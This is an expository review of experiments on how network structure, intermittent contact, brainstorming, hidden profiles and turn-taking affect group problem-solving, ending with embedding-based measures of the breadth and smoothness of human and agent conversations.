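In the experiments described so far, participants who try an answer learn how good it is. Shore and colleagues ran an experiment in which participants did not find out during a run which answers were correct. They adapted a game from the US Department of Defense in which 16 people try to predict who will carry out a terrorist attack, what the target will be, which country it will happen in, and when. Each problem had between 69 and 83 clues, some of them useless or misleading, and answering one of the four questions took about five clues on average. Participants started with two clues each and could search for more by keyword once a minute. They could pass clues to their neighbours in the network, attach notes to them, write down their own answers and look at their neighbours' answers. A run lasted 25 minutes, and each person earned up to 60 cents a minute for having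 correct answers written down.

This design separates the search for facts from the search for theories that explain them, two kinds of exploration that the other experiments combine. Shore and colleagues expected clustering to help with facts and hurt with theories. If Ana, Ben and Chloe all see what the others have found, Chloe won't waste a minute looking up the embassy again. But Ben and Chloe will also see that Ana suspects the embassy, and may stop considering the church.

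The experimenters compared four networks over 51 runs with 352 people. The "caveman" network had four tight groups of four, with links between the groups. The hierarchy had four such groups in a centralised arrangement. The rewired caveman network replaced some links inside the groups with shortcuts across the network. In the ring, each person had two neighbours. The table gives the networks' properties, followed by results estimated from Shore and colleagues' statistical models for people playing their first run on the first of three problem sets. Clustering runs from 0, where none of a person's contacts are linked to each other, to 1, where all of them are.

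| | Caveman | Hierarchy | Rewired caveman | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts per person | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 2 |
| Average distance in steps | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4 |
| Clustering | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Times the group found each distinct fact | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Distinct theories in the group | 35 | 36 | 41 | 41 |
| Pay per person per minute | 24.5¢ | 22.9¢ | 22.2¢ | 20.4¢ |

The caveman groups duplicated less of each other's searching than the rewired and ring groups did, but they wrote down about six fewer theories. The caveman structure therefore increased exploration in the search for information and reduced exploration of theories. The comparison with the rewired network is the most informative, because people in the two networks had almost the same number of contacts. The ring differs from the caveman network in both clustering and number of contacts.

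Less duplication mostly meant that people did less unnecessary work and received fewer clues they already had, rather than that the group learned more facts. Dividing the estimated number of finds in each network by the number of times the group found each fact gives 65 to 67 distinct facts in all four networks, which is most of what there was to find. Groups in the ring searched more to reach that total, making about 46 more finds than groups in the caveman network. If there had been thousands of facts, too many for any group to come close to finding them all, less duplication would probably have meant that the group knew more.

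The smaller number of theories can also be explained in more than one way. Shore and colleagues attribute it to copying. People in clustered positions did copy their neighbours' theories more often, and the theories they copied were more likely to be wrong. People with more contacts also copied more, but were no more likely to copy wrong theories. However, these are correlations between individuals, and the groups as a whole did not differ significantly in how much they copied. A well-informed group may also write down fewer theories because its members can rule out more wrong ones before proposing them.

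Facts mattered more than theories in this game, since the caveman groups proposed fewer theories than the rewired and ring groups but still earned more. The hierarchy was just as clustered as the caveman network, but its pay did not differ significantly from that of either the caveman or the rewired network, so the evidence that clustering raises pay comes largely from the caveman network. Practice affected pay more than the network did. Playing for the second time raised pay by about 7 cents a minute, while the best and worst networks differed by 4 cents. People in clustered positions earned no more than others in the same run, which makes sense if the whole group benefits when people avoid duplicating work.

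Shore and colleagues use the distinction to make sense of an older disagreement about whether more links help a group. In colouring games, which several researchers have run since 2006, each participant has to choose a colour that matches, or differs from, those of their neighbours. Participants have nothing to interpret, and they generally do better with more links because it helps to know what their neighbours' neighbours are doing. But in experiments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology around 1950, groups of five who needed to pool information did better when everything went through one central person than when all five could contact each other. People in those experiments could use only one link at a time, so extra links gave them more ways to send a message to the wrong person first. That disadvantage disappears when one message can reach everybody, as in a meeting.

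They advise sharing raw information widely within clusters while people are collecting it, and keeping theories private until later. They acknowledge that this is difficult because people decide what to look for based on some theory. An engineer who wants a better coating for electronics will not look up the sugar content of fruit, however well the team divides up the searching. A group that converges on one theory too early may therefore also stop finding certain facts.

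### Combining separate lines of work

A group that converges early on one line of improvement can also miss another that the best solution requires. Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd tested this in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (2016). Groups of six combined ingredients to make a remedy for an imaginary virus. Remedies could be improved along two separate paths, and the best ones needed products from both. In some groups, everyone could see everyone else's discoveries. Other groups were split into subgroups with limited contact.

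The fully connected groups learned from whoever was doing best, which sharply reduced the variety of their solutions. The partly connected groups kept more variety and produced complex remedies that no fully connected group made. Hemmatian and colleagues cite this experiment and the guessing game as cases in which links speed up the spread of solutions at the expense of exploration. Recovering from a poor choice is harder here than in the guessing game, where a group that gathers on the wrong peak needs only one person to leave it. If all six people have followed the first path because it gave good results sooner, no next step on that path leads to the best remedy, and no one has anything from the second path to combine with it. Someone would have to work through the second path from the beginning, accepting worse results on the way.

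The partly connected groups still needed some contact. Six people who never saw each other's work would keep both paths going, but each would have to complete both alone to combine them. Derex and Boyd designed the task so that the best solutions required both paths, so the experiment doesn't show how common such problems are. Many projects have this form, such as developing a product that needs both a new material and a new way to manufacture it. When one line of work is better than the other, a group that keeps both going spends effort on a second line it will never use.

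### Contact at intervals

A group can keep its members' solutions separate for a while by dividing into subgroups, or by having all members stop looking at each other's work for a few rounds. Ethan Bernstein, Jesse Shore and David Lazer tested the second method in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence* (2018). Groups of three looked for the shortest route through a set of cities, a task known as the travelling salesperson problem. Some participants saw the others' routes after every round, some only every third round, and some never.

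Groups in constant contact had better average solutions than groups whose members worked alone, because people with poor routes could copy better ones, but they found the optimal route less often. Groups in intermittent contact had average solutions about as good as those of groups in constant contact, and they found the optimal route about as often as groups whose members worked alone.

Independence helps a group's best solution because it gives the group several separate attempts. If each of three people has a 20 per cent chance of finding the optimal route alone, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 49 per cent. If all three adopt the same route in the first round and make similar changes to it, their combined chance is closer to 20 per cent. People who work apart for two rounds and then compare routes get most of the benefit of separate attempts, and they compare early enough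 to use what the others found. Solutions in the intermittent groups improved most in the rounds where people saw each other's routes again after a break. Even the strongest members could learn something then, because the weaker ones had had time to find good stretches of route that the strongest lacked.

In Fontanari and Rodrigues's simulations, restricting contact didn't help groups of fewer than about ten, but that threshold fell to two when agents copied almost constantly. Participants who see each other's routes after every round can copy that often, so the simulations don't rule out a benefit for three people. In a small group, how often people look at each other's work may matter more than who can see whom. In a related finding, Akçakır and colleagues' simulated groups did well in a dense network if they put off copying until after a period of collaboration.

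Bernstein and his co-authors found a similar effect in people working alone. When participants could save their best route and reload it later, their average improved but they explored less, much as happened under constant contact with others. Evidently, a person's own earlier success can discourage exploration in the same way as a neighbour's.

### What is missing compared with a discussion

These designs let the experimenter control participants' exposure to other people's answers. Participants don't talk and no one leads the group, so a difference between two networks can't be due to a more confident speaker or a better chair. Participants also don't have to wait for a turn, so they avoid the blocking that makes talking groups produce fewer ideas than people working alone. However, they can't do most of what people do in a discussion. On the oil map, a player who sees that a neighbour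 earned a lot at a certain spot can copy the location but can't ask why the neighbour drilled there, even though a good reason might apply to a dozen other places.

A conversation would also let people object. In the guessing game they don't need to, because a bad number gets a low score. Shore and colleagues' game has no score, and people in clusters picked up wrong theories from each other. The game also comes closest to conversation, as participants added notes to 63 per cent of the clues they shared. They could use the notes to argue about a clue but could not question each other in turn, so the experiment has breadth, in the number of theories, but nothing that corresponds to smoothness.

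Sharing was also unusually easy. When participants in that game shared information, they used all their available links 93 per cent of the time on average. They had no rivals to hide it from and no boss to impress. Colleagues who have to write an email or admit a mistake to share something will use fewer of their links, so the network on the organisation chart may be a poor guide to who knows what.

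Finally, none of these groups had to agree on a solution. Each participant kept their own answer to the end, so a group could hold several solutions at once, and the researchers could count the best one as the group's result. In Shore and colleagues' game, someone with the right target earned the full rate for it even if the other fifteen participants were wrong. A committee member with the right answer would first have to convince the others.

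## Experiments in which people talk

Psychologists have studied groups that talk mostly with two kinds of task: listing ideas, and choosing the best of several options.

### Brainstorming

Alex Osborn, an American advertising executive, popularised brainstorming in the 1950s. His rules were to produce as many ideas as possible, welcome wild ones, combine and improve on others' suggestions, and criticise nothing. Osborn thought that people normally hold ideas back, and that a longer list is more likely to contain a good idea. He also claimed that the average person can think up twice as many ideas in a group as alone.

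Taylor, Berry and Block tested this claim in 1958 by having people brainstorm for 12 minutes, either alone or in groups of four. They pooled the lists of people who had worked alone into "nominal groups" of four, which had nearly twice as many different ideas as the groups that talked. Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*, list 22 experiments of this kind. Nominal groups produced more ideas in 18 of them, and the other four, all with groups of two, showed no difference. Mullen, Johnson and Salas (1991) found in their meta-analysis, *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, that the loss grows with group size.

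The loss comes from brainstorming aloud together, not from Osborn's rules, which the people working alone also followed. In fact, *From Quantity to Quality* (Rietzschel, 2005) reviews evidence that people list more ideas when an experimenter asks for as many as possible.

### Why talking groups produce fewer ideas

Diehl and Stroebe tested three explanations. Group members may make less effort because nobody will know who contributed what (free riding). They may keep ideas to themselves for fear of what the others will think. Or they may lose ideas because they have to wait while others speak (production blocking). All three can happen at once in an ordinary meeting, so Diehl and Stroebe ran four experiments to separate them.

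The first experiment tested free riding. Schoolboys had 15 minutes to suggest ways of improving relations between Germans and foreign "guest workers", either alone or in groups of four. The experimenters told some boys that they would assess each person's ideas, and others that they would assess only the combined list. Expecting a personal assessment raised the output of talking groups from 24 ideas to 32. But it also raised the output of nominal groups, which pooled the ideas of four boys working alone, from 65 to 84, so free riding could explain only a small part of the gap between the two kinds of group.

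Fear of judgement was harder to rule out. In the second experiment, students worked alone. Those who believed that judges were listening behind a one-way mirror, or that psychology classes would watch a recording, listed about 26 ideas per topic, compared with about 47 for students who had no such audience. Fear can clearly reduce the number of ideas, but this experiment doesn't show that it causes the loss in groups.

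Diehl and Stroebe reasoned that if members of a group already fear each other's judgement, an outside audience should affect them little and should mainly reduce the output of people working alone. In the third experiment, the audience reduced the output of nominal groups more than that of talking groups, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only two groups in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Overall, the nominal groups produced twice as many ideas as the talking groups, 82 against 41.

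Diehl and Stroebe could not remove waiting from a conversation, so in the fourth experiment they added it to solitary work. Some participants sat in separate rooms, each with a microphone and a set of lights that showed when one of the other three was speaking. Some of them had to stay silent until all the lights were off, while others could ignore the lights. The topic was how to reduce unemployment.

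| Condition | Had to wait | Heard the others | Ideas per four people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking in one room | Yes | Yes | 56 |
| Separate rooms, lights and earphones | Yes | Yes | 38 |
| Separate rooms, lights only | Yes | No | 46 |
| Separate rooms, free to ignore the lights | No | No | 103 |
| Working alone, no lights | No | No | 106 |

The people with lights but no earphones had no reason to fear each other's judgement, because nobody in the group could hear them. They also expected the experimenters to assess them personally. Yet they produced fewer than half as many ideas as the people who could ignore the lights. The three conditions with waiting did not differ significantly from each other, nor did the two without waiting. There were only three groups per condition, but the effect of waiting was large enough to show clearly.

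In the groups that sat together, talk filled only 73 per cent of the session, so a shortage of speaking time does not explain the result. Waiting must therefore have affected how people thought of ideas as well as when they could say them. Diehl and Stroebe suggest that people can keep only a few ideas in mind at once, so someone holding an idea until their turn has trouble developing another. Stroebe and two colleagues still considered blocking the major cause of the loss when they reviewed three decades of research in *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (2014).

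### Ideas as a search through memory

In *How the group affects the mind* (2006), Bernard Nijstad and Wolfgang Stroebe explain the damage from waiting with a model in which people come up with ideas by repeatedly searching their memory. Each search has two stages. First, something such as the problem itself or a previous idea brings related knowledge to mind. Then the person uses that knowledge to produce an idea. For example, someone thinking about plastic waste might recall what a supermarket is like and then think of refill stations, a charge for bags, and selling fruit loose. When the supermarket prompts no more ideas, the person has to search for something else to start from.

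The model predicts that consecutive ideas will often be related, and that a related idea will come faster than an unrelated one. *The dual pathway to creativity model* (Nijstad, De Dreu and colleagues, 2010) reports that experiments have confirmed both predictions.

This means an interruption can prevent ideas that a person has not yet had. Suppose Ana has just thought of refill stations when Ben starts to speak. If she concentrates on remembering her idea until he finishes, she may stop thinking about the supermarket and never get to the loose fruit. She wouldn't notice that the group had lost an idea. To study such delays without the other effects of a group, Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx, in *Production blocking and idea generation*, simulated blocking for individuals at computer terminals. Nijstad and Stroebe conclude that taking turns interferes with both stages of the search.

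In the model, smooth conversation might also help people because other people's ideas can bring useful knowledge to mind. If Ben's remark is also about supermarkets, it may keep Ana's train of thought going, whereas a remark about fishing nets would force her to start again. However, Diehl and Stroebe did not vary how closely remarks followed from each other. Their participants produced no more ideas when they could hear the others than when they could not, so any benefit from related remarks was too small to make up for the waiting.

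Hearing related ideas may also keep people on the same subject. Rietzschel describes a 2002 experiment in which Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx showed people ideas while they brainstormed. Those who saw only a few kinds of ideas produced as many ideas as those who saw a varied set, but of fewer kinds. If remarks in a conversation work the same way, a conversation that flows smoothly would help a group go deeper into a subject but make it cover somewhat less ground.

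Reading other people's ideas can narrow the range of ideas a group produces, even when nobody has to wait for a turn. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a study in which Nicholas Kohn and Steven Smith asked students for ways to improve their university. Some students could read the ideas of three others in a chat window, where anyone could type at any time. Nominal groups, in which people worked alone and their ideas were pooled afterward, produced more ideas and more kinds of idea. Kohn and Smith suspected that an idea someone has just read comes to mind so easily that it blocks ideas of other kinds.

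People in a group may not notice that they are producing fewer ideas. In one of Rietzschel's experiments, pairs of students who talked for 20 minutes produced 28 ideas, while pairs who worked separately produced 52. The ideas were about equally original and feasible on average, but the students who talked were more satisfied with the quality of theirs. One explanation, which The Psychologist reports from another study, is that the continuous activity in a group makes members feel that it is making progress even when they are contributing nothing themselves. A smooth conversation would presumably strengthen that feeling, so people's impression of how well a meeting went is weak evidence of what it produced.

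### Working alone first

A company looking for a new product would rather have one excellent idea and 99 bad ones than 100 decent ones. *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* (Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich, 2010) therefore compares groups by their best ideas. The expected quality of the best idea depends on the number of ideas, their average quality and how much their quality varies. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 12 ideas is on average about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 28 about 2.0. Each extra idea therefore helps, but less than the one before. To benefit from its best idea, a group must also recognise it.

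Girotra and colleagues asked 44 students trained in generating ideas to think of new products for the student market. Groups of four either worked together for 30 minutes, or worked individually for 10 minutes and then together for 20. Each group then had five minutes to agree on its five best ideas. Every student worked both ways, on a different kind of product each time. A panel of business students then rated the commercial value of each idea from 1 to 10.

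| | Alone first, then together | Together throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas per group | 28 | 12 |
| Average rating of all ideas | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Average rating of the five best ideas | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Average rating of the five ideas the group chose | 4.6 | 4.8 |

Working alone first gave groups more ideas and better ones, and the advantage was greatest among the best ideas. But the five ideas these groups then chose were not significantly better than the other groups' choices, despite the small difference in the last row. In both arrangements, the chosen ideas scored about the same as the group's average idea, so picking five at random would have worked about as well. When potential customers rated how likely they were to buy each product, the ideas chosen by groups whose members had started alone scored somewhat higher than the other groups' choices, but still only about as high as their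 own groups' average idea.

Discussion may have contributed to the poor choices. The students in the alone-first arrangement also ranked their own ideas before they met, and these rankings matched the panel's ratings more closely than the rankings made by either kind of group. When a team must agree on a single idea, as in Hu and colleagues' plastic-waste task, a poor choice can waste everything the team gained from a wide search.

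Part of the problem may be that people prefer practical ideas. The pairs in Rietzschel's experiment also chose their favourite ideas, which were more feasible than the average idea on their lists but less original. Longer lists don't necessarily lead to better choices either. Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe note in *Effects of Problem Scope and Creativity Instructions on Idea Generation and Selection* that earlier research found no relation between the number of ideas people had and the quality of those they selected.

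Girotra and colleagues also tested the common belief that groups do well because members build on each other's ideas. For each idea, three judges counted how many of three features it shared with the previous one. For a sports product, the features were the type of product, the sport and the main benefit. Consecutive ideas were more alike in the groups that worked together throughout. But ideas that built on the previous one were no better than other ideas, and in one analysis they were worse.

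This comes close to testing smoothness, though it compares ideas on a list rather than remarks in a conversation. It also leaves cause and effect unclear, because the researchers did not assign some groups to build on ideas and others to avoid doing so. A group may make small changes to its last idea because it has run out of better ones.

Starting alone resembles the intermittent contact that helped groups find the shortest route in the study by Bernstein and his co-authors. *Making Group Brainstorming More Effective*, which draws on computer simulations of associative memory, recommends that brainstormers too alternate between working alone and working in a group. It also recommends exchanging ideas in writing, which lets everybody contribute at once.

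### Narrow questions and original ideas

A group that covers many kinds of idea has a good chance of finding an unusual one, but a person who stays with one kind for long enough may also find one. Rietzschel asked 102 students to brainstorm alone for 20 minutes. Half looked for ways to improve education in their psychology department, while the other half looked only for ways to improve its lectures. The two halves produced about the same number of ideas, but the ideas about lectures were slightly more original, scoring 2.33 on a five-point scale compared with 2.18.

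The proposed explanation is that people begin with whatever comes to mind most easily. Someone with a broad question can list the obvious ideas about lectures, then exams, then the library, while someone asked only about lectures soon runs out of obvious ideas. In line with this, students with longer lists had more original ideas on average when the question was narrow, but not when it was broad.

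Lectures may be an easier subject to be original about. Another of Rietzschel's experiments avoids this problem by asking everyone the same question, how people can stay healthy. Beforehand, some of the 93 students answered questions about their own eating habits. Nutrition then made up 32 per cent of their ideas, compared with about 20 per cent for students who had answered questions about politics or none at all. Their nutrition ideas were also more original. Questions about sport had the same effect on ideas about sport. Questions about hygiene led to more hygiene ideas but not more original ones, though few students suggested any hygiene ideas. None of these questions changed the average originality of a student's whole list.

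Nijstad and colleagues combine such findings in their dual-pathway model, in which people can reach original ideas through flexibility (switching easily between approaches) or persistence (sustained effort on a few of them). They measure flexibility by the number of categories a person's ideas fall into, and persistence by the average number of ideas per category. Someone with 12 ideas in six categories averages two per category, while someone with 12 in three categories averages four.

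Across ten studies by Nijstad and colleagues, with 1,439 participants, originality correlated at 0.34 with flexibility and 0.12 with persistence. The evidence for persistence is therefore weaker, though they point out that averaging across a person's categories can hide deep work in one of them. Persistence also takes time to produce original ideas, because the obvious ideas in a category usually come first and a short meeting may end before a group gets past them.

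Flexibility is close to breadth in a conversation, but persistence differs from smoothness because it ignores the order of ideas. A group that returns to bottle deposits every ten minutes may produce many ideas about deposits, even if each return changes the subject abruptly.

Most of this evidence comes from people working alone, but Rietzschel also tested pairs. When both members had first written about nutrition, 39 per cent of the pair's ideas were about nutrition, compared with 18 per cent for pairs who had written nothing. The pairs who had written about nutrition also had more original ideas about it. Whether the pair talked or worked separately made no significant difference. When one member had written about nutrition and the other about hygiene, the pair's nutrition ideas were as original as when both had written about nutrition, so a group may be able to go deeper into one subject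 without every member concentrating on it.

### Facts that only one person knows

Members of a group may hold all the facts needed to find the correct answer and still choose the wrong one. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe must choose between refill shops and a bottle deposit, and each advantage in the table counts equally.

| Advantage | Ana knows | Ben knows | Chloe knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refill shops are popular | Yes | Yes | Yes |
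| Refill shops are cheap to set up | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A deposit reduces litter | Yes | No | No |
| A deposit pays for itself | No | Yes | No |
| A deposit works in every shop | No | No | Yes |

Each of the three group members knows the same two advantages of refill shops and a different advantage of the deposit, so all three arrive in favour of refill shops. Together they know three advantages of the deposit, which makes it the better choice. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because the members can see which option is best only by pooling the facts that each of them alone knows.

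Stasser and Titus (1985) introduced the method in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. Groups of four students chose one of three candidates for student president, one of whom had more good qualities than the others. When every member read all the information, 83 per cent of the groups chose the best candidate. In other groups, the experimenters divided his good qualities among the members so that each saw only a few. Only 24 per cent of these groups chose him when most members first favoured the same weaker candidate, and 12 per cent when members were split between two weaker candidates by the information they read. Between a fifth and a quarter of these members had preferred him before the discussion, so discussion did not correct their first impressions.

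Shared facts are more likely to come up in discussion by chance alone. If each person who knows a fact has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning it, a fact that only one member of a four-person group knows has a 30 per cent chance of coming up, while a fact that all four know has a chance of $1-(1-0.3)^4$, or 76 per cent. People are also more likely to mention facts that support their current preference, and in a hidden profile that preference is wrong.

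Shared facts are also more comfortable to talk about. Wittenbaum, Hubbell and Zuckerman (1999), in *Mutual Enhancement*, found that people judged themselves and their partners more competent when they exchanged facts that both already knew. If Ana says that refill shops are popular, Ben can agree and Chloe can add that they are cheap. If Ben says that a deposit pays for itself, nobody else can confirm it, and he has interrupted a discussion that was going well. Talking about refill shops would probably be smoother, but it would lead the group to the wrong choice. That shared facts make conversation smoother is an inference, because hidden-profile experiments usually record which facts people mention rather than how closely each remark follows the last.

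Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*. Groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information. They also mentioned far more shared facts than unshared ones.

Lu and colleagues compared two measures of how well groups pooled their information. The first was the proportion of unshared facts that came up at least once, and the second was the proportion of the discussion that dealt with unshared facts. Both were associated with better decisions, the first more strongly, so bringing out many unshared facts helped more than spending a long time on a few. Whether people met in person or communicated by computer made no difference, which suggests that waiting to speak is not the main obstacle here.

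Disagreement at the start may help a group, although it didn't in Stasser and Titus's experiment. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck, Mojzisch and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, found that groups solved more hidden profiles when members began with different preferences, even if nobody preferred the right option. These groups discussed the information more intensively, since people who already agree have little reason to keep asking for facts.

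Hidden profiles are artificial, and nobody knows how often real groups face them. In most decisions, the facts everyone knows may well point to the right option, so concentrating on them would do no harm. The experiments matter most for groups of specialists, because each member is there to contribute knowledge the others lack.

### Turn-taking and collective intelligence

When useful facts are spread across a group, it seems important that everyone gets to speak. The best-known evidence for this comes from *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris, Pentland and colleagues, 2010). In the study, 699 people worked in groups of two to five on tasks that included puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiations over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others.

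People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a single factor called general intelligence. Woolley and colleagues calculated a similar factor for groups, which they called collective intelligence. It accounted for more than 40 per cent of the variation in the groups' scores and predicted how well they later did on a more complex task, such as playing draughts against a computer.

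This factor had a correlation of only 0.15 with the average intelligence of a group's members, and 0.26 with their skill at reading emotions from photographs of eyes. In the groups whose speech the researchers recorded with wearable devices, it had a correlation of −0.41 with how unevenly people shared the speaking turns, so groups in which a few people dominated the conversation tended to do worse.

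People can speak equally often while ignoring each other, so equal turns do not guarantee a smooth conversation. Woolley and colleagues also did not control who spoke, so it is uncertain whether sharing turns made the groups perform better. Poor performance may instead have led to unequal turns, because members of a group that is doing badly may give up and leave the talking to one or two people.

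Other researchers have disputed the main finding. In *Smart Groups of Smart People*, Bates and Gupta (2017) ran three studies with 312 people. Individual intelligence accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between their groups, and they found no support for an effect of turn-taking. In *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, Credé and Howardson (2017) reanalysed data from earlier studies and argued that the scores did not support a general factor. They suggested that some of the apparent pattern could come from groups that made little effort on any task.

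Riedl, Kim, Gupta and colleagues (2021) replied with *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups*, a larger analysis of 1,356 groups from 22 studies. They found good evidence for a general factor, and how members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did. Two of the researchers had also worked on the original study, so independent confirmation would be valuable. The analysis makes it more plausible that the quality of collaboration matters on many tasks, but it doesn't settle whether equal turns improve a group's results.

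The hidden-profile experiments suggest that the benefit of equal turn-taking would depend on what people say. Someone who never speaks cannot contribute a fact that only they know. But if Ana, Ben and Chloe take equal shares of the turns and talk only about refill shops, they will still overlook the deposit.

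## How breadth and smoothness of conversation are measured

To measure breadth or smoothness, a researcher needs to know how close any two remarks are in meaning. Girotra and colleagues had three judges compare each product idea with the one before it. Hu and colleagues had 3,574 agent conversations, each limited to 30 or 60 turns, which was far too many turns to compare by hand, so they used a program to turn each remark into an embedding and measured the distances between the embeddings.

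### Embeddings and cosine distance

Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, which are lists of numbers. Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, the first for how much a remark is about money and the second for how much it is about living things. Ana's deposit on bottles might get (4, 0), Ben's compostable bottle (7, 4), and a seaweed farm (0, 2). On graph paper, these are three arrows starting from the same corner. The deposit points along the bottom edge, at 0°, the compostable bottle about 30° above it, and the seaweed farm straight up, at 90°.

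Researchers usually compare the arrows' directions and ignore their lengths. The cosine similarity of two embeddings $a$ and $b$ is

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the matching numbers, and the bottom is the product of the arrows' lengths. For the deposit and the compostable bottle, the top is 4 × 7 + 0 × 4 = 28, the lengths are 4 and about 8.06, and the similarity is about 0.87. Cosine distance is one minus the similarity, or about 0.13 here. The distance is 0 for arrows that point the same way, 0.5 at 60°, 1 at 90° and 2 for opposite directions.

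Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, and a person usually can't say what any one of them stands for, but the calculation is the same. Similarities between real texts also tend to cover only part of the possible range. *Using Semantic Uncertainty to Estimate Transition Relevance in Turn-taking* (2026) compared short phrases using one embedding model. Paraphrases had an average similarity of 0.86, and unrelated phrases still averaged 0.65, an angle of about 49°. The examples below use right angles to keep the arithmetic easy, but two unrelated remarks in a real transcript may be much closer together.

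### Discursive diversity

One way to measure breadth is by how far apart speakers are in the meanings they express. Lix, Goldberg and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning Differences*, did this for software teams that communicated through Slack. They used Word2Vec, a program that learns an embedding for each word from the words that tend to appear around it. They trained it on the teams' own messages so that the embeddings would reflect how software developers use words. For example, the words closest to "bug" were "issue", "crash" and "problem".

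Lix and colleagues then averaged the embeddings of all the words a person wrote in a day. If $W_i$ is this average for person $i$ and the team has $N$ members, the team's discursive diversity is

$$DD=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\bigl(1-\cos(W_i,W_j)\bigr)$$

Suppose Ana and Ben both talk about deposits, at 0°, and Chloe talks about seaweed, at 90°. Ana and Ben are at distance 0 from each other, and each is at distance 1 from Chloe. The formula counts every pair twice, so the distances add up to 4. It also includes each person's distance from themselves, which is always 0, so it divides by 9. The discursive diversity is therefore 4/9, or about 0.44, which is lower than the average distance between two different people, 2/3.

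Including these zeros makes the score depend on group size. If all members' vectors are at right angles to each other, a group of three scores 0.67 and a group of six scores 0.83. This matters less when researchers compare a team with itself at different times, as Lix and colleagues did, but the number of people who write anything can still vary from day to day.

Discursive diversity can also fail to detect breadth. If Ana, Ben and Chloe each spend half the day on deposits and half on seaweed, their averages are the same and the score is zero, even though the team has covered both subjects. The score doesn't depend on the order of the messages, so it can't measure smoothness.

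### Nine measures of a conversation's path

Hu and colleagues embedded each turn as a whole and treated the conversation as a path from one embedding to the next. In the formulas below, $e_i$ is the embedding of turn $i$, $n$ is the number of turns, $\bar e$ is the average of all the embeddings (the conversation's centre), and $d$ is cosine distance. Six of their nine measures matter most for comparing human and agent groups:

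- **Local coherence** is the average similarity of each turn to the next: $\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\bigl(1-d(e_i,e_{i+1})\bigr)$. High values mean a smooth conversation.
- **Global coherence** is the average similarity of the turns to the centre: $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1-d(e_i,\bar e)\bigr)$. Low values mean a broad conversation.
- **Path length** is the sum of the distances between consecutive turns: $\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}d(e_i,e_{i+1})$.
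- **Maximum distance** is the distance between the two turns that are furthest apart: $\max_{i,j}d(e_i,e_j)$.
- **Semantic spread** is the standard deviation of the turns' straight-line distances from the centre: $\mathrm{SD}\bigl(\lVert e_i-\bar e\rVert\bigr)$.
- **Curvature** is the average angle between one step and the next: $\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{i=1}^{n-2}\arccos\frac{\Delta_i\cdot\Delta_{i+1}}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert\,\lVert\Delta_{i+1}\rVert}$, where $\Delta_i=e_{i+1}-e_i$ is the step from turn $i$ to the next.

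The other three measures are the convergence ratio, the topic switching rate and the revisit score. The convergence ratio measures how much closer together the turns are in the second half of the conversation than in the first. To calculate the topic switching rate, a program sorts the turns into three clusters and finds the share of steps that move from one cluster to another. The revisit score is the highest similarity between any turn in the last 30 per cent of the conversation and any turn in the first 30 per cent.

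Suppose the four ideas from the plastic-waste conversation are arrows of length 1, with the deposit at 0°, the compostable bottle at 30°, seaweed packaging at 60° and the seaweed farm at 90°. The group could raise the ideas in that order, or it could raise the deposit first, then the seaweed farm, the compostable bottle and the packaging.

| Measure | 0°, 30°, 60°, 90° | 0°, 90°, 30°, 60° |
|---|---|---|
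| Global coherence | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Maximum distance | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Semantic spread | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Local coherence | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| Path length | 0.40 | 1.63 |
| Curvature | 30° | 165° |

Both orders contain the same ideas, so breadth doesn't change. Each step in the gradual order is 30°, with a similarity of 0.87. In the other order, the steps are 90°, 60° and 30°, with similarities of 0, 0.5 and 0.87, which average 0.46. Hu and colleagues list path length as a measure of how broadly a conversation explores, but here it is four times as long in the second order, even though breadth is the same.

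Global coherence is closely related to discursive diversity. When all the embeddings have length 1, one minus the square of global coherence equals the discursive diversity the group would have if each turn came from a different speaker. In the example, both are about 0.30. The measures differ mainly in that global coherence compares turns, while discursive diversity compares people.

Hu and colleagues standardised their measures, so each value is the number of standard deviations above or below the average conversation. This is why global coherence can exceed 1, even though an average similarity can't. The refining conversation about competitions to cut plastic use had a global coherence of 2.20, and the wide-ranging conversation that ended with living organisms had one of −0.91.

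### What path length, spread and curvature show

Path length adds up the same distances that local coherence averages, so the two are linked:

$$\text{path length}=(n-1)\times(1-\text{local coherence})$$

If two conversations are equally smooth, the one with the shorter path has fewer turns. At a local coherence of 0.7, for example, a conversation of 30 turns has a path length of 8.7, and one of 60 turns has a path length of 17.7. Hu and colleagues describe a short path with high semantic spread as "efficient exploration", but their statistical model controls for local coherence, so a short path may mostly reflect a short conversation. In one of their protocols, the discussion ended as soon as all the agents agreed, so a short path could be a sign of early agreement.

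Path lengths are also hard to compare between people and agents because they depend on the number of turns. Twelve of the human discussions contained 1,501 utterances in total, or about 125 each. If each utterance counts as a turn, a human conversation will have a much longer path than an equally smooth 30-turn agent conversation.

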